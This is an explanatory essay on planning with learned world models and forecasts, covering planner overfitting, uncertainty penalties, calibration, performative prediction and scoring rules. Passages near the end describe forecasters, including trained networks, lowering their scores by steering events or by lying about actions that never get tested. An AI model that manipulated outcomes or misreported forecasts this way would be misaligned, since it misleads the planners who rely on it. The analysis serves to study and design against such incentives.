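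Planners can do better by looking less far ahead. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fitted models to small amounts of data from randomly generated problems with ten states. Planners with a shortened horizon usually chose better policies than those with the true one, and the best horizon grew as the models saw more data. Making the planner choose some actions at random had a similar effect. Both changes restrict which policies the planner can choose, and the researchers prove that

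loss ≤ loss from the restriction + 2 × largest error in the value of any allowed policy.

Allowing more policies reduces the first term because the best allowed policy improves. But it can increase the second, since the model may be badly wrong about one of the new policies.

### Why a longer search can give a worse plan

On Wall, the search's plan after 11 rounds solved 56% of 148 problems, compared with 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Over the same rounds, the model predicted that the plans were getting closer to the goal. Tian and colleagues also ran 50 candidate plans from the same round and compared their predicted and true scores. At round 10, about 85% of a predicted difference between two plans appeared in their true scores. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors. The optimizer's curse works the same way, but here each round also creates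 new options that resemble the luckiest ones so far.

The errors on Wall were traced to faulty training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved only one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would take the agent, so the search chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal.

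The table shows how often the final plan succeeded with different remedies, and how many problems the search solved in some round but no longer solved by the end.

| Planner on Wall | Problems solved | Solved problems lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 39% | 52% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% | 37% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% | not reported |
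| Round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| Model retrained on corrected positions | 82% | 5% |

The round-trip check uses a small second network to estimate which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't match those estimates. Because this compares a plan's actions with their predicted consequences, it can catch some errors that don't show up in the model's scores. When Tian and colleagues tried to identify failing plans from the predicted states alone, their best score on Wall had an AUROC of 0.56, hardly better than guessing.

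The harm from a long search depends on the model and the task. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. Searching again after acting also helps. On Wall, a planner that stopped each search after 10 rounds and could make a second plan solved 88% of problems without any other remedy.

More search helps when the training data cover the actions the planner is considering. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, trained models that generate a video of what a robot's action would do. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one. In a simulated block-pushing task, the robot took its default action in most of the training clips. When 5% of clips showed other actions, evaluating 128 candidate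 actions instead of 16 reduced regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, the same increase in candidates took regret from 0.75 to 0.77.

### How search finds error bars that are too narrow

A planner can try to use error bars to avoid plans with uncertain results, but its search can also find plans whose error bars are wrong. Suppose it compares a million plans, all truly worth 0, using a model that estimates the standard deviation of its errors as 1 for every plan. That estimate is right for 99% of the plans, but for the other 1% the true standard deviation is 5. The model's 90% error bars still cover 89.4% of outcomes overall, so it would pass almost any calibration check.

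To be careful, the planner subtracts five standard deviations from each estimate. The best-looking plan for which the model's standard deviation is accurate then scores about −0.1. The best-looking of the other plans has an estimate of about 19 and a penalty of only 5, so it scores about 14. The planner chooses it and gets 0. If the model's standard deviation had been accurate for these plans too, the penalty would have been 25 and the planner would have avoided them.

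The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure a model's uncertainty on held-out data that resembles its training data, but a planner goes to the states where the model predicts good results, and calibration can fail there.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The standard defence is to penalise uncertainty, as in the example, but at every step of the rollout. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used this for offline reinforcement learning, where a program has to learn a policy from recorded data without trying anything out. They replaced the predicted reward r for action a in state s with

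r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Their guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. It also requires λ to be large enough to cover the most reward that such an error could cost. Write J(π) for the true total reward of policy π, Ĵ(π) for the model's prediction of it, and U(π) for the total of u along the predicted path. Under these conditions Ĵ(π) and J(π) differ by at most λU(π). The planner chooses the policy π* with the highest penalised score, so for any other policy π,

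J(π*) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − λU(π*) ≥ Ĵ(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The chosen policy is therefore almost as good as any policy that stays where u is small. But the first step of this argument fails if u underestimates the model's error anywhere the chosen policy goes. A bound that holds in 95% of cases isn't enough, because the search may choose a policy that reaches the other 5%.

The theory also requires a very large penalty. If all we know about the rewards is that they lie between 0 and 1, and the planner discounts each later step by 1%, λ has to be 99. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities then reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, nearly the maximum reward, so the planner would hardly do anything unfamiliar.

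In practice, Yu and colleagues chose λ themselves. For u, they trained an ensemble whose members each predict a standard deviation, and used the largest. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee, but it worked fairly well. The method did better with the penalty than without it on 11 of 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots. Its average score was 37 with the penalty and 24 without, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert one scores 100. In a harder test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run would have earned a reward of 2,312 on the new task. The method earned an average of 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

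This approach is still common. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same estimate of u, but warns that it may not match the real error far from the data and that λ needs careful tuning. Researchers differ on how serious the mismatch is. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says error and uncertainty are typically highly correlated outside the training data. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) found that error generally rose with ensemble disagreement in well-covered regions, but that outside them the relation was weaker and error did not always rise with disagreement.

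Penalties have given smaller benefits in some recent tests. On Wall, penalising disagreement raised success from 39% to 61%, well short of what corrected data achieved. All five models probably learned from the same faulty positions. If so, they shared the largest error, and their disagreement didn't reflect it. Tian and colleagues expect search to exploit learned reward models too, which score outcomes instead of predicting them. An ensemble of reward models trained on the same judgements could also share errors that their disagreement wouldn't reflect.

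Kim and colleagues compared several penalties across four tasks. When 5% of training clips showed unusual actions, regret was 0.26 without a penalty, 0.28 with a penalty based on the spread of one model's predictions, and 0.24 with a penalty based on ten models. When 25% of clips showed unusual actions, the figures were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.13. The planner without a penalty already tended to choose actions common in the data, which may explain why the penalties made little difference.

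### Does recalibrating the model improve the plans?

A planner can try to correct the model's probabilities instead of penalising uncertainty. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a world model is calibrated, the value it predicts for a policy equals the policy's true value. Across all cases, a calibrated model predicts each state exactly as often as it occurs, so it gets the average reward right.

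The theorem concerns an average over the states that the policy visits, and it requires the model to be calibrated on those states. But a planner compares many policies, most of them never run, and a model calibrated on one policy's states may not be calibrated on another's. Malik and colleagues address this with a loop in which the planner acts, adds the results to its data, retrains the model, recalibrates it on a held-out part of the data and plans again. The model then learns about the states that its own predictions led the planner to visit. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses a similar loop, retraining a model on the true results of the action sequences that the planner proposes.

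The first planning test used sales records for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Each day the planner sampled 5,000 possible order sequences for the next five days, estimated their results with a model of demand, and placed the first order of the best sequence. It aimed to minimise the number of units that spoiled plus the number that customers wanted but could not buy.

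| Planner | Units spoiled | Units out of stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Original model | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Rule of ordering up to 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the total by 18% (the paper's text gives 14%). With the original model, the planner had kept too little stock. Recalibration led to more waste but far fewer empty shelves.

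In this task, the planner couldn't steer towards days on which the demand model was wrong, because the shop's orders didn't affect what customers wanted. Malik and colleagues also tested simulated robots, whose actions do determine which states they reach. They recalibrated the ensemble that controlled the robots after every trial. On a running robot, the planner came close to the best known performance with half as much experience as the previous leading method needed. Results on two other robots were also favourable, though less striking.

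Small improvements in calibration may make no difference to a planner. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested planners that use forecasts of where people will move to avoid colliding with them. Planners succeeded more often when the forecasts were close to perfectly calibrated, but modest reductions in calibration error brought no noticeable benefit. Malik and colleagues suggest that calibration might not matter because a planner needs only the right ranking of its actions, which a miscalibrated model can still provide.

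### Being hard to predict is different from being dangerous

In a July 2026 experiment, an uncertainty penalty made a robot less safe. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre square with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot used lidar, which measures distances with beams of light, and couldn't directly observe how the obstacles were moving. At each step the planner compared 50 action sequences by their predicted distance from the goal plus λ times a measure of risk.

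Wang tried four measures of risk: how much the models' predictions of the next state differed, the output of a small network trained on past collisions, the predicted time until the robot came too close to an obstacle, and the robot's smallest predicted distance from an obstacle. The table shows the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

| Weight λ | Model disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
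|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Wang's explanation is that disagreement shows where the next state is hard to predict, which has little to do with where the obstacles are. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, because the models could predict the surroundings quite well once the robot had seen the obstacle. Disagreement was often highest in open space, where the robot was safe, so penalising it pushed the robot into narrow gaps that were predictable but dangerous. The models passed a standard calibration test, so poor calibration doesn't seem to be the cause.

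The explanation is plausible, but the rise from 26% to 34% is weak evidence by itself. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. Wang used the same layouts for every measure, which allows a more sensitive test, but reports such a test only for the comparison between disagreement and the learned predictor. Collision rates also ranged from 12% to 38% across the four types of model Wang compared, and it isn't clear which type produced the figures in the table. The ensemble had only three members, and for single models Wang used dropout instead.

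The comparison also favoured the obstacle-based measures. Apart from the risk term, nothing in the planner's score discouraged collisions. The time and distance measures used a map of the obstacles' current positions, so they gave the planner both a reason to avoid obstacles and the information it needed, while the disagreement penalty provided neither. MOPO uses its penalty for a different purpose, to stop the planner from overestimating a reward that already includes everything that matters. Wang's result is good evidence against using uncertainty as a substitute for a measure of danger, but much weaker evidence about MOPO's original use.

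Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in its path can cause a collision. Wang says uncertainty penalties give more sensible results where everything is visible and outcomes change smoothly. In any setting, it is worth checking on held-out data whether a risk measure predicts the outcome to be avoided before adding it to a planner, and the check takes little effort. Disagreement predicted collisions with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the learned predictor.

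### World models that report their own uncertainty

Some recent world models predict a range of futures instead of one. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot looking for a fridge that is out of view. A model that predicts a single future will put the fridge where it usually was in the training data. Their model learns to generate several possible futures from the same history and actions, and the planner uses the variance among them as its measure of uncertainty.

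The planner then adds this uncertainty to a plan's score instead of subtracting it, because a robot searching for a hidden goal has to look where it doesn't know what it will find. On tasks with hidden goals, the method matched or beat the alternatives, with a success rate up to 22% better than LeWorldModel, an earlier model that predicts one future. A bonus for uncertainty is reasonable when a wrong guess only leads to a detour, but it would be reckless for a robot that could fall down the stairs.

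The variance in this model represents uncertainty about what the robot can't see, and the model learns how large to make it from the range of futures in its training data. The variance is useful, but it may still be small when the model is wrong about something unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues object to uncertainty penalties because generative models can be confident far from their training data.

They instead estimate from the training data how often the robot took each action in similar scenes, and combine this with the model's error on held-out clips. They trust a decision only if its predicted advantage remains after allowing for both sources of uncertainty. In the simulated block-pushing task, the decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Only 22% passed, so the planner needs another way to handle most decisions.

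The same information helped them decide what data to collect. They started with a model that had seen very few unusual actions, added 300 new clips to its training data, and retrained it. Regret fell to 0.38 when they collected clips where the model was most uncertain, and to 0.30 when they collected clips where the training data had gaps.

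## What if acting on a forecast changes the outcome, or the forecaster has a stake in it?

Forecasts of loan defaults, traffic jams and election results can change those outcomes, whereas a Weather Service forecast of a river's crest doesn't change the crest. The theorem that a planner should act on fully calibrated forecasts assumes that the action doesn't change the chances of the outcomes. Where that assumption fails, error bars that were right before anyone acted on them may be wrong afterwards. The forecaster may also be able to improve its score by influencing events instead of predicting them well.

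### Self-consistent forecasts

A forecast is self-consistent if it is right once people have acted on it. If g(f) is the true chance of an event when the published forecast is f, a self-consistent forecast satisfies

g(f) = f.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the chance of default is 4% plus 0.6 times the bank's forecast. A forecast of 4% would then lead to a default rate of 6.4%, and only a forecast of 10% would match the rate it leads to.

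There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose that a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money, and that they rush whenever the published chance of failure is above 50%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% are both self-consistent. A forecaster who published 5% for every such bank and one who published 90% would both pass a calibration check, although the second would cause most of the failures they predicted.

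Sometimes no forecast can be right, because the response to it changes the chance of the outcome. Suppose a town puts up a temporary barrier, at a cost of 10 units, whenever the forecast chance of a 100-unit flood is above 10%. In a week when the river has a 40% chance of rising high enough to flood the town, a forecast above 10% leads the town to put up the barrier, which reduces the chance of a flood to zero, while a forecast of 10% or less leaves it at 40%.

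Economists and sociologists have argued about this for a century. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. In 1954, Herbert Simon, as well as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that self-consistent forecasts exist. For a yes-or-no event, if g is continuous, its curve starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting probability. The town's response isn't continuous, and its curve jumps over the diagonal at 10%.

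Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get around such jumps by randomising. In the example, it could forecast exactly 10% in a quarter of these weeks and 10.1% in the rest. Floods would happen in 40% of the first group and none of the second, or 10% of these weeks overall. The forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated under any check that treats 10% and 10.1% as practically the same. But the town would pay an average of 17.5 units a week, compared with 10 if it always put the barrier up in these weeks.

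The town would do better to ask how likely a flood is if the barrier stays down. That chance is 40% whatever the town decides, so a forecaster can state it without guessing how the town will respond to the forecast.

### Refitting to outcomes that the forecast has changed

Forecasters usually respond to a run of errors by refitting their models to recent data. This works for the bank, whose forecasts start at 4%, rise to 6.4%, 7.8% and 8.7%, and approach 10%. For the town, refitting makes the forecast alternate between 40% and 0% forever.

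Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a single self-consistent model if

ε < γ / β,

where ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes shifts per unit of change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss function and β limits how quickly its slope can change. When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, the condition is that outcomes always move by less than the forecast does. The bank's outcomes move 0.6 times as far, so each refit removes 40% of the remaining error.

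A stronger reaction can make refitting fail even when everything is continuous. Suppose an app predicts f minutes for a drive, drivers avoid the road when f is high, and the drive actually takes 66 − 1.2f minutes. The self-consistent forecast is 30. If the app starts at 25, the drive takes 36 minutes. If it then predicts 36, the drive takes about 23, and the swings keep growing. If the app instead moves its forecast only halfway to the latest drive time, its forecasts are 25, 30.5 and 29.95, and they approach 30. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a regularised version of refitting that similarly prevents large jumps between successive models.

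A self-consistent forecast may still be a poor one. In an example of Perdomo's, an event's true chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. The calibrated forecaster mixes forecasts of 50% and very slightly more, and has an average squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who always says 0% is off by one point, but has an average squared error of only 0.01. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that self-consistent models can be arbitrarily worse than the best one available.

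Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should steer events as well as predict them accurately. This makes sense if the score includes what people want, such as fewer cases of heart disease, but it is worrying if the score measures only accuracy. In the example, forecasts of 100% and 0% have the same squared error, but the event nearly always happens after the first and hardly ever happens after the second.

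### A robot among pedestrians

A robot that drives among pedestrians needs error bars on its predictions of where they will walk. Engineers can record pedestrians near the robot and use conformal prediction to set the width of the error bars, but the coverage guarantee requires the recordings and the next drive to be exchangeable. If narrower error bars let the robot drive closer, people will step aside or hurry across, and the recordings will no longer show how people behave around it. Refitting the error bars changes their width again, which changes how the robot drives and how people react.

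In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and one pedestrian who reacts to it. The planner draws a circle of radius r around each predicted position of the pedestrian and keeps the car a set distance outside all the circles. The pedestrian moves away from the car, more strongly when the car is closer, but the model that predicts the pedestrian's path ignores the car. The researchers wanted the circles to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of drives.

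When the radius was refitted to 1,000 new drives after each update, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. This was probably because the first radius was deliberately large, which kept the car so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted. The recorded errors were therefore small, so the next radius was small too, and the car came close enough to make the pedestrian move outside the circles. Fitting the radius once and keeping it also led to coverage near zero.

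Their remedy limits how far an update can move the errors and widens the circles by that amount. Let q be the radius that would have covered 90% of the latest drives, with a small allowance for sampling error. Let κ be a limit on how many metres the errors can grow for each metre by which the planner changes the radius. The new radius r′ is safe if

r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

When the recorded errors call for a smaller radius, the smallest safe choice is

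r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

If r is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres. Of this, 0.8 metres covers the errors already seen, and the other 0.24 metres covers any new reaction to reducing the radius by 0.96 metres.

After every update, the method guarantees with 95% confidence over the recorded drives that the next radius will contain the pedestrian's path at least 90% of the time. In the simulation, the coverage rate stayed at the target throughout, while the radius shrank and settled at about 0.78. A radius fitted only once was about 0.54, which allowed more direct routes but rarely contained the pedestrian.

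This guarantee assumes a limit on how strongly people react, instead of assuming exchangeability. Researchers can calculate that limit for a pedestrian they have programmed, but they would have to estimate it for real pedestrians, and the guarantee would fail if someone reacted more strongly than estimated. The planner also has to start with a safe radius. The 5% risk of a bad set of recordings applies to each update separately, so the theory doesn't guarantee that twenty updates in a row will all be sound.

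The radius is certain to settle only if κ is below one third, a self-consistent radius exists, and each round has enough data. In a second simulation, with one drone flying among five others, κ was 0.6, but the radius still shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five updates. None of the methods, including plain refitting, caused collisions. The researchers explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training, so their behaviour changed little. This test shows that the method can make a planner less cautious, but not that the planner needed the method for safety.

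### Iterating until the error bars settle

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, accept that the early error bars may be wrong and aim for ones that are right at the end. Their robots drive, recalibrate the error bars, and adjust the width most of the way to the new value. They repeat this until the width hardly changes. If each change in the distribution of paths leads to a smaller change in the next round, the width converges to a self-consistent value, at which the error bars have their stated coverage.

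The tests used simulated vehicles crossing each other's paths. Only one vehicle used error bars in the two-vehicle runs, while all of them did in the three-vehicle runs. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions.

| Method | Two vehicles: positions outside the error bars (target 15%) | Two vehicles: successful runs | Three vehicles: positions outside the error bars (target 10%) | Three vehicles: successful runs |
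|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error bars | – | 57% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated each round | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated each round, with the prediction model retrained | 4.1% | 97% | 7.1% | 97% |

Calibrating once made the error bars much too wide with two vehicles, where some runs ended in deadlock, and much too narrow with three. The direction of the error would have been hard to predict.

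The guarantee covers only the settled state, and getting there could be dangerous on a real street. In simulations with two vehicles and no retraining of the prediction model, 6.5% of runs in the second round ended in a collision, compared with 0.5% in the fourth. The settled state also may not last. With three vehicles and no retraining, the error bars began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran the simulation for longer, which they take as a sign that the self-consistent point was unstable.

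*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) again guarantees every update, this time for teams of cooperating robots. Robots on the same mission affect each other, so the method counts each mission as one case per robot type, however many robots took part. If no new margin satisfies the safety condition, the team goes back to its cautious starting margin.

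This approach suits cooperating robots better than pedestrians because engineers know how their own machines will react. For six simulated drones sharing a load, Cherenson and Panagou calculated κ from the control program and from assumed limits on the errors in lifting force. κ was about 0.11 for light drones and 0.32 for heavy ones, and no simulated reaction exceeded these limits. The final error bars covered 99.93% of missions with light drones and 96.11% with heavy ones, against a target of 90%. In a separate test with ground robots and drones flying in formation, coverage fell below the target for a version that ignored the reaction, and more robots hit obstacles after its first update.

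Keeping the guarantee makes progress slow when reactions are strong. In the formation test, κ was 9.4 for the ground robots and 10.3 for the drones. By the formula for the new radius, each update can remove at most about a tenth of the unnecessary width when κ is 9.4.

### When a worse forecast gets a better score

All these methods assume that the forecaster is trying to be right. Proper scoring rules are supposed to ensure this, but the proof that honesty minimises the Brier penalty holds only if the forecast can't change the event's chance.

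Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing if a famous forecaster says 50%, and that chance rises by one percentage point for every five points added to the forecast. (The biased-coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 paper has the same form.) A forecast of 75% matches the chance it produces, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.188. If the forecaster says 83% instead, the true chance is 77%, but the expected penalty falls to 0.183. Exaggerating lowers the expected penalty because it makes the bill's passage more certain and therefore easier to predict.

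Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, take up the problem of designing scores for such cases. For a yes-or-no event, the size of the exaggeration depends on the shape of the rule. Any smooth proper score can be written as G(f) + G′(f)·(Y − f), where G is a convex function, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and higher scores are better. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

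f − g(f) = g′(f)·G′(f) / G″(f).

If G(f) = exp(kf), the right side is g′(f)/k. With g′ = 0.2, as in the example, and k = 20, the forecaster exaggerates by one point instead of almost seven. But this rule multiplies the stakes by about seven for every ten points that the forecast rises, so a few confident forecasts would dominate anyone's total score. To choose k, the planner also needs an upper bound on how strongly the forecast affects the event.

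### When the planner tests only the action it chooses

A planner can avoid the circularity of the flood forecast by asking for the chance of each outcome under each action. But the planner takes only one action and never learns what would have happened under the others.

Suppose the town can install pumps, which have a 60% chance of keeping it dry, or use sandbags, which have a 10% chance. It will choose the option with the higher forecast and score the forecaster only on that option, using the Brier penalty. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because the town will choose the pumps. A forecaster who says 5% for the pumps and 10% for the sandbags expects a penalty of only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because the town will choose the sandbags, and the 10% forecast for them is accurate. The forecaster has this incentive to lie even without gaining anything from the flood itself.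 A dishonest forecaster's calibration record will look perfect, because the town never tests the false forecast for the pumps.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with introducing this decision problem in 2010 and proving an impossibility result for planners who use such forecasts to pick the best action. Part of the difficulty is that if the town in the example always takes the action that looks best, the score can't depend on the accuracy of the forecast for the rejected action.

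The town can still give the forecaster a reason to recommend the right action. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a proposal by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in which the forecaster picks the action and receives a reward proportional to the planner's utility. A bonus of 1 point for a dry town has a similar effect. A forecaster who is honest about the chosen action then expects −0.24 + 0.6 = 0.36 points from the pumps and −0.09 + 0.1 = 0.01 from the sandbags. The sandbag forecast remains untested, so the town can't use it to decide whether the pumps are worth their extra cost.

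The bonus stops working in a decision market, where several traders revise the forecasts in turn. Each trader receives the new forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score, for the chosen action only, so the bonus cancels out. Suppose the market's forecasts are 80% for the pumps and 30% for the sandbags, and the last trader knows the true chances are 70% and 65%. If the trader corrects both forecasts, the town chooses the pumps and the trader expects to earn 0.1² = 0.01. If the trader instead lowers the pumps to 60% and corrects the sandbags to 65%, the town chooses the sandbags, which are the worse option, and the trader expects to earn 0.35² ≈ 0.12. The trader earns more this way because the market's forecast for the sandbags was further from the truth.

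### Choosing at random

The known repair is for the planner to take every action some of the time. *Joint Scoring Rules* credits it to Yiling Chen and colleagues (2011), who showed that a planner can obtain accurate forecasts for all the actions if each has some chance of being chosen. The planner divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it, as inverse probability weighting did for the refugees. If π(a) is the probability of choosing action a and S(a) is its expected score, the forecaster's expected total is

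Σ π(a)·S(a) / π(a) = Σ S(a), summed over the actions.

The probabilities of choosing each option cancel out of the expected penalty, so the forecaster can't gain by changing which option the town prefers. Suppose the town takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a total penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. One who says 5% for the pumps expects 0.63, because the town will still install them 5% of the time and then multiply the penalty by 20.

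To keep the forecaster honest, the town uses sandbags in 5% of cases even though it knows that pumps are better, which lowers its average chance of staying dry from 60% to 57.5%. It could choose sandbags less often, but then the forecaster's score would depend on rarer and larger penalties. At a probability of 1%, the town would use sandbags about once in a hundred decisions and multiply the forecaster's score for that decision by 100. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a machine-learning forecaster needs more and more data as this probability shrinks.

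The planner must also be willing to carry out the bad action when the random draw selects it. A website can show a few visitors its less promising design, but a town that builds one levee a century won't let a random draw commit it to the weaker design. If the forecaster knows this, the threat of a test won't influence the forecast.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making several forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss. If two forecasters know the same things and each receives their own score minus the other's, an easily predicted action raises both scores equally, so neither gains from steering the planner towards it. But the decision market example suggests that if one forecaster is badly informed about an action, the other may still gain from getting that action chosen.

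A trained network can have these incentives without being paid, because training rewards good scores. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how to use powerful predictive models safely, assumes a model that makes each output its best prediction and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Whether training produces such a model depends partly on what the training rewards. A network fitted to a fixed record of past events can't improve its score by changing those events. But if developers adjust a network according to how well its published forecasts score, they also reward any forecast that made the world more predictable.

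## Can error bars cover futures the forecaster has not thought of?

In theory, a forecast can easily spread probability over every possible outcome. A bell curve around 49 feet with a standard deviation of 2 feet gives some probability to every possible river crest, including one above 60 feet. But it puts the chance of that crest at about one in 50 million, a figure that depends entirely on the shape of the curve. A distribution also covers only the kind of outcome that someone chose to describe, so a forecast of the river's crest leaves out the ways a town can flood without the river rising over its levee.

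### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they had a single probability distribution and were maximising expected utility. The theorem requires a list of possible states of the world, each detailed enough to settle the result of every action. Savage admitted that nobody could write such a list, even for planning a picnic or playing chess. People instead work in what he called a small world, which includes only the differences between states that seem to matter.

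The invented town chose a 53.9-foot levee and calculated a 0.7% risk of flooding, assuming that the only danger was a crest above the levee. If the levee also has a 2% chance of giving way at a lower water level, the true risk is about 2.7%. The town's calculated risk would then be wrong even if its forecast of the crest were perfectly calibrated.

Höltgen argues that every probability depends on choices about what to ignore, even in a casino. Gamblers who give every number on a roulette wheel the same chance are ignoring how the wheel and ball are moving. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device to predict the results more accurately, and used it successfully in casinos.

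A forecaster can complete any list of outcomes by adding "something else", but this doesn't help a planner much. The entry still needs a probability, and the planner can't work out the utility of an action under an outcome that hasn't been described. But leaving the entry out gives it a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule a possibility that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Parker and Risbey, in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, give the example of Reliability Ensemble Averaging, a method for climate projections that assigns zero probability to any range of change that none of its models predicts.

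The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) between "risk", meaning chances that people can measure, and "uncertainty", meaning those they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as a cost of production. Knight thought many business decisions were different because each situation was too unusual to group with similar cases. Without similar cases, nobody can check whether a forecast is calibrated. The difference is one of degree, and a town with twelve spring forecasts on record is somewhere in between.

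### The chance that the analysis is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, the probability that a planner needs is

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but the planner thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the planner's estimate of the risk. The total is then about 10,000 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The same doubts would change a stated risk of 10% by only about 0.01 percentage points.

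Most research probably has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

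An analysis can fail in its calculations, its model or its background theory. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

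Particle physics concerned Ord and colleagues most. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance that it would produce a kind of matter that could consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody is left to make observations on a destroyed planet. But after correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

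A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the total risk depends heavily on P(X | not A), the risk if the analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues set this value at 1 in 1,000 in their example, which gives a total risk of about 1 in a million. Setting it at 1 in a million instead would give a total of 2 in a billion. They acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to use. A planner could reasonably start with the probability they would have given the disaster before reading the report, but for a new kind of experiment that may also be a guess.

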